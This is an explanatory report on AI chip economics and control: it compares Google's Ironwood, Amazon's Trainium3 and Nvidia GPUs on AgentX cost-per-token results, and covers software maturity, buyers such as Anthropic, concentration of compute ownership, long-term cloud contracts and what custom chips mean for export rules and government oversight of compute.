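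Two conditions of the test put Nvidia at a disadvantage. Blackwell GPUs, unlike Ironwood, can calculate with 4-bit numbers, and Nvidia still led at that precision, with some loss of quality. Nvidia's racks of 72 linked GPUs, called GB200 and GB300 NVL72, can also run prefill and decode on separate groups of chips. Google does this for its own models, but its software for outsiders was not ready. A GB300 rack set up this way delivered about 30% more per dollar than Ironwood at mid-range response times, even when Ibarra and colleagues used Google's own lower cost for the TPU.

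In November, *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) reported AgentX results on four models. On GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, Ironwood was the cheapest chip at 8-bit precision, with 1.2 to 2.7 times the tokens per dollar of the B200, the B300 and AMD's MI355X. Nvidia's GPUs beat it by switching to 4 bits, again with some loss of accuracy. On Qwen 3.5, with prefill and decode now separated, Ironwood beat the GB300 at every speed when both used 8 bits, and roughly matched it when the GB300 used 4. Nvidia responded with a new 4-bit entry, which was still 1.64 times worse per dollar across most of the speed range. The analysts think Nvidia could still regain a slight lead on this model.

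The other two results were closer. On Kimi K3, Ironwood delivered 1.15 to 2.5 times the tokens per dollar of several GPUs, including the GB200, but was only competitive with the GB300. It was also competitive on Muse Spark Open, a Meta model designed with GPUs in mind.

How a TPU compares with Nvidia's GPUs depends heavily on which Nvidia system is tested. SemiAnalysis' *Qwen 3.5 397B-A17B · Performance per Dollar* compares the B200 and GB300 on agent traffic at 4-bit precision. At 299 tokens a second per user, the GB300 delivered nearly four times the B200's output per dollar. That gap is larger than any lead over Nvidia published for the Ironwood TPU, so a win over the B200 alone is weak evidence that TPUs beat GPUs.

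### Trainium3's two headline numbers

Amazon's first results followed at the end of November, on GLM-5.2/5.3 at 4-bit precision. Chen and colleagues report that Trainium3 delivered more performance per dollar than every other accelerator except Nvidia's Vera Rubin, at every speed. News reports gave two very different figures for its lead over the GB300. EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026) gives both, 4% in its headline and "up to 2.28 times as much performance per dollar" in its text.

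The figures are compatible if the 4% refers to tokens per chip, which the article doesn't specify. SemiAnalysis estimates that a Trainium3 costs its owner $1.05 an hour and a GB300 $2.31, or 2.2 times as much. Multiplying 2.2 by 1.04 gives 2.29, almost the same as the larger figure. *Amazon's Trainium3 Beats Nvidia's GB300 on Cost in New Agent Benchmark* (Faisal, 2026) lists the lead at four speeds, and dividing each by 2.2 gives the implied per-chip comparison.

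| Tokens per second per user | Trainium3's tokens per dollar (GB300 = 1) | Implied tokens per chip (GB300 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| about 140 | 1.98 | 0.90 |
| about 190 | 2.18 | 0.99 |
| about 250 | 2.28 | 1.04 |
| about 350 | 2.01 | 0.91 |

By this calculation, a Trainium3 chip did slightly less work than a GB300 at three of the four speeds. Chen and colleagues credit the chip's design as well as Amazon's low costs. The design may well explain how such a cheap chip keeps up with a GB300, but nearly all of Trainium3's lead comes from its price.

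Trainium3 was slower to start answering than the GB300. EconoTimes reports a 90th-percentile wait for the first token of 4.5 seconds on Trainium3 and 1.8 on the GB300. That delay is long relative to a coding agent's short replies. At 250 tokens a second, the median reply of 444 tokens takes 1.8 seconds to generate, so with the wait included it would finish after 6.3 seconds on Trainium3 and 3.6 on the GB300. An agent that makes fifty requests in a row could take a couple of minutes longer on Trainium3.

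Faisal reports that Vera Rubin, the system built around Nvidia's newest GPU, produces 3.3 times as many tokens per dollar as Trainium3, according to Nvidia's own figures on the SemiAnalysis dashboard. Amazon's advantage is therefore over the previous generation of GPUs. Ibarra and colleagues forecast that Google's TPU 8i, which can calculate with 4-bit numbers, will be competitive with Rubin.

### How far to trust the results

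The most important number in these comparisons is SemiAnalysis's estimate of what a very large cloud company would pay to own each chip, which few outsiders can check. If Trainium3 really cost $1.50 an hour, its best lead over the GB300 would fall from 2.28 times to 1.6 times. SemiAnalysis also labels the Trainium3 figures a preview that may change.

Most customers rent chips, and the price includes the cloud company's profit. Aigazine describes a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis that used rental prices, with Llama 3.3 70B running at 30 tokens a second. A million tokens cost $1.06 on Nvidia's H100 and $5.13 on Google's TPU v6e. The TPU rented for only $2.70 an hour, but a low hourly price doesn't help if the chip processes too few tokens. Both chips are old, and the TPU is a generation behind Ironwood, so the gap may have closed since.

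The chip makers also tune their own entries. Ibarra and colleagues say that preparing Qwen 3.5 for Ironwood took hundreds of engineering hours, and they thank a long list of Google engineers. Shan and colleagues say Nvidia put engineers and AI agents to work at night and on weekends after Google's Qwen result. A customer with an unusual model shouldn't expect the same results. SemiAnalysis publishes its code and test logs, and both Nvidia and AMD engineers contributed to AgentX, which makes outright manipulation harder. Companies have also donated more than $50 million of hardware to the project, according to 龙's *SemiAnalysis创始人：推理或超越石油成全球最大市场*, a Chinese summary of Dylan Patel's Sequoia interview. The donors include Amazon, Google and OpenAI, which all have competing chips.

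AgentX covers only a few models, and all its traffic comes from one coding agent. It also doesn't grade the answers, so a buyer can't use it to judge whether the accuracy lost at 4-bit precision matters for a particular job.

### What the makers claim

Some makers' claims fit these results much better than others. Amazon says that a Trainium3 server of up to 144 chips can match or exceed the throughput of Nvidia systems with 72 GPUs. If 144 chips only match 72 GPUs, each chip does half a GPU's work, which at SemiAnalysis' hourly costs would be an advantage of about 10% per dollar over the GB300. Trainium3's AgentX results were far better than this claim implies.

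Nvidia claims much larger gains for Vera Rubin. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reports that on coding-agent traffic, Nvidia measured up to 30 times the GB300's throughput per megawatt and a cost per token 35 times lower. Yet if Rubin delivers 3.3 times as much per dollar as Trainium3, and Trainium3 about twice as much as the GB300, then Rubin delivers closer to seven times as much per dollar as the GB300. The two comparisons may use different models and speeds. Near the highest speed an older chip can reach, its throughput falls towards zero, so almost any newer chip will look dozens of times better.

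A SemiAnalysis model put Google's own cost of owning Ironwood servers about 44% below that of Nvidia GB200 servers, according to Longport's *SemiAnalysis in-depth interpretation of TPU*. Commentators often say that Ironwood is 44% cheaper than Nvidia's chips, but the figure is a modelled difference in hourly cost for Google alone. For Anthropic, which rents from Google, the difference was about 30%. More recent SemiAnalysis estimates of $1.03 an hour for Google's Ironwood and $1.86 for a GB200 give nearly the same gap as the original 44%, at 45%. Google would save 44% per token only if the two chips handled equal numbers of tokens per hour. If Ironwood handled 80% as many, the saving would be 30%.

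### Can outsiders program them?

Amazon's Trainium chips used to be awkward for anyone used to GPUs. PyTorch, the framework most AI researchers use, normally runs each operation immediately, which makes errors easy to find. Trainium's older software collected operations and compiled them later, and researchers had to insert markers throughout their code. This was more of a problem for training research than for inference, where a model's design seldom changes.

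*Amazon's Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King* (Chen and Patel, 2026) describes an October trial in which SemiAnalysis engineers used Amazon's new software, TorchNeuron, on Trainium3 racks for a couple of weeks. TorchNeuron runs PyTorch in the normal way, and in theory most programs need little more than "cuda" changed to "neuron". The engineers liked it and preferred Amazon's tool for finding slow code to Nvidia's and AMD's, but they hit a couple of bugs and judged the software "nowhere close to the maturity of the CUDA ecosystem".

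Google is making a similar change. Its earlier software translated PyTorch models into JAX, Google's own framework, and the extra layers caused many problems. The replacement, TorchTPU, lets PyTorch treat a TPU as an ordinary device. In early September it was still in private testing, and Google planned to release it as open source in October. Google is also working with the developers of vLLM and SGLang, the two main open-source programs for serving models. In September, support for newly released models in these programs was still concentrated on Nvidia chips and passable on AMD chips, while TPU owners had to wait for it.

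Even with TorchTPU, getting good speed takes expert work. In Qwen 3.5, for example, the key-value cache has only two parts, called heads. If eight processors share every request, each head has to be stored on four of them, so the system keeps four copies of the cache. Google's engineers added a mode in which each processor handles its own requests and keeps one copy of both heads, which leaves room for more users. A cloud customer without such engineers depends on Google to find and fix problems like this for every popular model.

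Two of the four November results came from outside companies, Inferact for Kimi K3 and RadixArk for Muse Spark Open. This is progress, but the two firms maintain vLLM and SGLang and work closely with Google, so they are not typical customers. Chen and Patel add that AI coding agents are helping Amazon's team improve its software quickly, as Dwarkesh Patel predicted in the Huang interview. Nvidia has help from coding agents too.

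### Who is buying

Anthropic is an enormous customer for TPUs and Trainium, though Huang went too far when he claimed in April that it accounted for all of their growth. Ibarra and colleagues say Anthropic has committed to more than a million TPUs, buying about 400,000 outright and renting the rest. They expect it to use more TPUs than Google DeepMind by 2029. Peake writes in *AI Chip Architectures* that Anthropic also runs Claude on over a million Trainium chips.

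The evidence for other buyers is weaker. Shan and colleagues name Oracle, OpenAI and Meta as TPU customers. According to SemiAnalysis, Anthropic and Google publicly confirmed their deal in October 2025. For the other three, the firm relies mainly on its own supply-chain research, which it also sells to investors. It does link to an OpenAI job advertisement for a TPU compiler engineer, which suggests serious interest but doesn't show how many chips OpenAI would buy. Trainium had won over OpenAI and Apple as well as Anthropic, according to the headline of a TechCrunch article that Peake cites, published in March 2026, a month before Huang's interview. If even a few of these customers buy in quantity, Huang's "all" is wrong, but so far only Anthropic's orders have well-documented numbers.

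The makers of custom chips also still offer GPUs. Google (2026) published ten results in the November round of MLPerf Training, an industry benchmark of how fast systems train models, using both its own Ironwood chips and Nvidia's Grace Blackwell. Amazon plans to buy 2 million more Nvidia GPUs. Customers are clearly still buying GPUs, as Nvidia's data-centre revenue reached $107.6 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, up 110% from a year earlier.

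Revenue, however, is a poor measure of how much computing power each side supplies. In the MBI Deep Dives example, Nvidia receives $30,000 for a GPU, while Broadcom receives $8,000 for its part in an equivalent custom chip. If the chips were equally fast, each extra dollar of Broadcom's revenue would represent about as much added computing power as four extra dollars of Nvidia's. Nvidia's sales can therefore double in a year while its share of new computing power falls.

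## Who controls computing power when clouds design their own chips

If Nvidia's share falls, more companies will be designing AI chips, but there may not be more companies owning them or more factories making them. Google's TPUs have made chip design less concentrated, but they have helped make Google the largest owner of AI computing power, and they depend on the same Taiwanese manufacturer as Nvidia's GPUs.

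### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 Google owned computing power equal to about 5 million H100s, the most widely used Nvidia GPU in 2023 and 2024. This was roughly a quarter of the world's total. Google's own TPUs supplied almost 4 million of the 5 million (likely range 3.1 to 4.5 million), while the other hyperscalers had bought mostly Nvidia chips. Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) gives Epoch's figures as about 2.5 million for Amazon, 2.25 million for Meta and just over 1 million for Oracle. Epoch AI puts the combined share of Google, Amazon, Meta, Oracle and Microsoft at 71%, up from 63% in early 2024, which implies about 3.4 million for Microsoft. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or computing power they rented abroad.

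Custom chips explain only part of this concentration. Without TPUs, the same five companies would still own about 64% of the remaining computing power, and Google would presumably have bought more GPUs.

Epoch AI compares chips by dividing each one's peak 8-bit speed by that of the H100. Ironwood is about 2.3 times as fast, so a million Ironwoods count as 2.3 million H100s. Epoch says the method is most accurate for training. For decode, memory bandwidth is a better guide, and it gives quite different results for some chips.

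| Chip | H100s by 8-bit speed | H100s by memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| Google TPU v5p | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Google TPU v6e | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Google Ironwood | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| OpenAI Jalapeño | 1.7 | 4.6 |

Ironwood reached customers only in late 2025, so Google's total must include many older TPUs. Epoch's measure understates the decode performance of some of these chips and overstates that of others, so Google's lead in inference could be larger or smaller than its lead in the table of owners.

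Epoch leaves out Microsoft's Maia and Meta's MTIA because the two companies make far fewer chips than Google and Amazon. This hardly affects the 2025 figures. Meta's second-generation MTIA has less than a fifth of an H100's 8-bit speed, so even half a million of them would have added only about 4% to Meta's total. But the million Maia 300 chips that Microsoft plans could equal up to 3.4 million H100s, as much computing power as Microsoft owned at the end of 2025. Epoch's ownership shares also stop at that date because its figures for early 2026 were not yet final.

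Companies that use AI chips often don't own them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, which owned very little hardware, used the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s in December 2025. Google DeepMind used about 1.58 million (it could be from 1 million to 2.5 million), less than a third of what Google owned. The rest served Google's products and cloud customers. Anthropic used about 1.19 million, almost all of it rented.

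Legal ownership is also becoming harder to determine. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how Anthropic is getting more than a gigawatt of systems built with TPUs, which Google designed. A company set up for the deal borrows up to $34.5 billion from investors, buys the racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold, and it covers most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt. Epoch AI counted every TPU as Google's for 2025, but it plans to revisit that rule now that outside sales have begun.

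### Who makes them

TSMC manufactures the main AI chips of Nvidia, Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory. A new chip designer therefore competes with existing ones for the same manufacturing capacity and memory. If packaging or memory limits production, each extra custom chip means roughly one fewer GPU, and the world's total computing power barely changes.

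A million of Microsoft's Maia 300 chips will need 8 million memory stacks, so Microsoft will depend less on Nvidia but just as much on the memory makers.

In July 2025 Morgan Stanley forecast that Nvidia would take about 60% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity in 2026 and Broadcom about 15%, mostly for Google and Meta. The largest TPU orders came after this forecast, so Broadcom's share may well be higher now. The forecast still helps explain why Nvidia's large advance purchases are valuable, since a rival with a better chip can't sell many if Nvidia has already reserved the packaging.

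Broadcom has become a second point of dependence. It helps design chips for Google, Meta and OpenAI, and now also finances customers. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes an agreement that lets Anthropic pay the rent on its Broadcom equipment with up to $42 billion of notes instead of cash. The notes normally carry 9% interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt. If Broadcom ran into trouble, several supposedly independent chip programmes would suffer at once.

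### Renting from a rival

A company that owns the chips, the cloud and the models can decide how much computing power to give its own researchers and how much to rent out, and other AI laboratories can't buy that control. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a warning in Anthropic's stock market prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs". The three could also learn how Anthropic's business works from its orders and use that knowledge to compete with it.

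Anthropic's contracts tie it to these suppliers for years. The terms in the table come from *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), which uses the first version of the filing. The updated minimums come from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | Runs until | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | at least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | only after a serious breach by Google |
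| Amazon | at least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | only after a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | after a serious breach, or for capacity never delivered |
| SpaceXAI | up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |

Anthropic owes the first three minimums, $276.2 billion in all, even if it doesn't use the capacity. It expects to spend another $125–150 billion on TPU capacity from Google and other providers, delivered between 2028 and 2031.

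The suppliers are also investors. Amazon will provide up to $15 billion more in steps of $5 billion, each dependent on Anthropic reaching a computing capacity milestone. Google's further $20 billion depends partly on Anthropic's revenue and partly on its computing agreements with other companies. The agreements cap Amazon's stake at 12% and Google's at 14.99%, although each investor can waive its own cap. The shares they bought this year carry no votes. Amazon and Google have influence mainly because they supply the chips and the money to pay for them.

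AI laboratories can depend on competitors for GPUs as well as for custom chips. SpaceXAI, for example, rents Nvidia GPUs to Anthropic and also builds competing models. But a laboratory that falls out with one GPU supplier can move its software to another, while Trainium capacity has so far come only from Amazon. Either company can cancel the SpaceXAI contract with three months' notice, which makes it much easier for Anthropic to leave than its other contracts but could also leave Anthropic short of capacity.

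Anthropic protects itself by using several kinds of chip. It says it trains and runs Claude on Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs, so it can match each job to the chip that suits it best. According to Forlini, the company spent years on software that spreads its work across them. This flexibility gives Anthropic bargaining power, but few smaller companies could afford to do the same.

Anthropic is also arranging its own data centres, under the name Anthropic Direct, and has agreed to pay $125.2 billion in rent over five years. This makes it less dependent on cloud companies, but it may still depend on their chips. In the TPU deal that Epoch describes, Google also guarantees part of the rent on the data centres where the chips will run.

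### Custom chips for sale

The opposite view is that custom chips are spreading control over computing power because their owners have started selling them. Companies that once had to accept Nvidia's prices and wait for its deliveries can now buy chips from Google, and soon from Amazon.

Google has moved quickly to sell its TPUs. *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* (Ghoshal, 2026) reported in July that TPUs were starting to become a hardware business, though Google still kept most of them. By October, sales of TPU systems were "a meaningful contributor" to Google's cloud revenue growth, according to *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU 'Extraordinary Demand'* (Haranas, 2026). *'The next generation of AI will require a diverse range of compute'* (Hale, 2026) reports that Oracle will offer TPUs in 2027, becoming the first rival cloud to do so.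 In August, Morgan Stanley forecast that Google's sales of TPU systems would grow from 0.3 gigawatts in the second half of 2026 to 3.2 gigawatts in 2027 and 4.2 in 2028, according to IEEE ComSoc.

Google has also helped to create a cloud company, now called Crux AI, to rent out TPUs. The investment firm Blackstone announced the joint venture with Google in May 2026. 李, in *AI算力投资再加码，黑石据称准备大幅提高谷歌TPU采购量*, says Blackstone initially put in $5 billion, borrowing could raise the total to $25 billion, and the venture aims to have 500 megawatts running in 2027. Blackstone reportedly now wants several times as many TPUs as it first planned. On 2 December, 财联社's *谷歌基础设施负责人：公司预计将建立更多合作伙伴关系来销售其TPU芯片* (2026) reported that Google expects to add more sales partners after Oracle and Crux.

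So far, though, these chips are going mostly to very large companies. *Meta Nears Deal to Lease 375MW of Google TPUs* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Meta is close to leasing about three-quarters of Crux's planned 2027 capacity, although the terms could still change. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's deal with Google and Broadcom covers 3.5 gigawatts from 2027. That is more than Morgan Stanley expects Google to sell to all customers that year. A small company may find TPUs easier to rent than before, but it will be competing with Meta and Anthropic for them.

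Amazon's chips, meanwhile, will be available outside the company only as a rented service until its Trainium3 sales begin in 2027.

More sellers should eventually push prices down. Morgan Stanley expects Google to earn a gross margin of about 30% on TPU systems, far below Nvidia's 75%. The gap overstates how much cheaper TPUs are, because Google's costs already include Broadcom's profit, but it leaves Google plenty of room to undercut Nvidia. Nvidia's margin has barely fallen so far, and there is little sign that competition has forced it to cut prices, though it may be offering customers better terms in other ways, such as earlier delivery or investment.

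Nvidia also works against concentration among owners by supporting smaller clouds that compete with the hyperscalers, because customers that don't design chips are less likely to leave. In September 2025 one of these clouds, CoreWeave, disclosed a $6.3 billion agreement that requires Nvidia, until April 2032, to buy any capacity CoreWeave can't sell. Nvidia invested another $2 billion in the company in January 2026. According to Epoch's methodology, Nvidia's sales in the quarter ending that month grew fastest among customers other than the five hyperscalers. The smaller clouds give buyers more providers to choose from, but they depend on Nvidia for chips and for some of their funding. Google's support for Crux and for Anthropic's data centres follows much the same pattern.

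Power over chip prices is becoming less concentrated, while power over who gets chips is partly moving from Nvidia to Google. This matters because Google has a stronger reason than Nvidia to favour itself. Nvidia earns most of its money by selling chips, whereas every TPU Google sells to Anthropic is one that Google DeepMind can't use.

### What changes for governments

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments can regulate advanced AI through its hardware. Large data centres are hard to hide, sellers can refuse to supply a user, officials can count chips and measure their speed, and very few companies make the chips. These features could help governments see who is building powerful systems, steer resources towards beneficial uses and enforce rules. The paper also warns that such measures could threaten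 privacy and concentrate power.

Concentrated ownership makes the first of these tasks easier. Reliable reports to a government from five American companies would cover 71% of the world's AI computing power. But those companies would also have more influence over the rules, and officials who depended on them for information would find it harder to challenge them. Analysts quoted by Network World worry that so few owners could set the pace of AI's development.

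Custom chips make computing power harder to count. Nvidia's GPU sales appear in its revenue, but when Amazon installs a Trainium chip in its own data centre, it has no customer sale to report. In *AI Chip Sales*, Epoch AI is most confident in its figures for Nvidia, which publishes revenue and some shipment numbers, and least confident in those for Trainium, which rely on indirect evidence. It bases its TPU figures mainly on Broadcom's revenue.

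Outside sales will create more records, but these may not be useful. The price of each group of chips is blacked out in Anthropic's published contracts. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and found 18 business relationships, only four of which were named in both sets of documents. For example, Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to the cloud company Akamai, but its prospectus does not mention Akamai.

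Chip factories can give governments better information than sales figures can, because TSMC knows how many chips it makes for each customer, including those never sold. American export rules already make some use of this. Under a January 2025 rule, chip factories must presume that an advanced processor is a restricted AI chip unless its designer has approval or the chip passes other checks. The first list of approved designers included Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta as well as Nvidia.

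The export rules make no exception for custom chips. The version issued in October 2023 scores a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. Data-centre chips that score 4,800 or more need a licence for export to China. The H100 scores about 15,800, Trainium3 about 20,000 and Ironwood about 37,000. In January 2026 the US government began considering licences case by case for chips that score below 21,000 and have less than 6.5 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth. Based on published figures, Trainium3 falls under both limits and Ironwood exceeds both.

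These rules control where chips go, but the 2023 version did not generally stop foreign companies from renting them over the internet. As more chips stay inside American clouds, enforcement depends more on what cloud companies know about their customers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud companies keep records for governments, check what large customers are doing and cut off those that break the rules. This could work well when the customer is a separate company, as when OpenAI rents from Oracle, but less well for Google DeepMind, because Google would be checking itself. In that case, governments would need outside auditors or their own inspectors.

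Having more chip designers also complicates hardware rules. A government that wanted every AI chip to report its location could once have covered most of the market through an agreement with Nvidia. It would now also need Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI to build the feature into chips with different designs and software.
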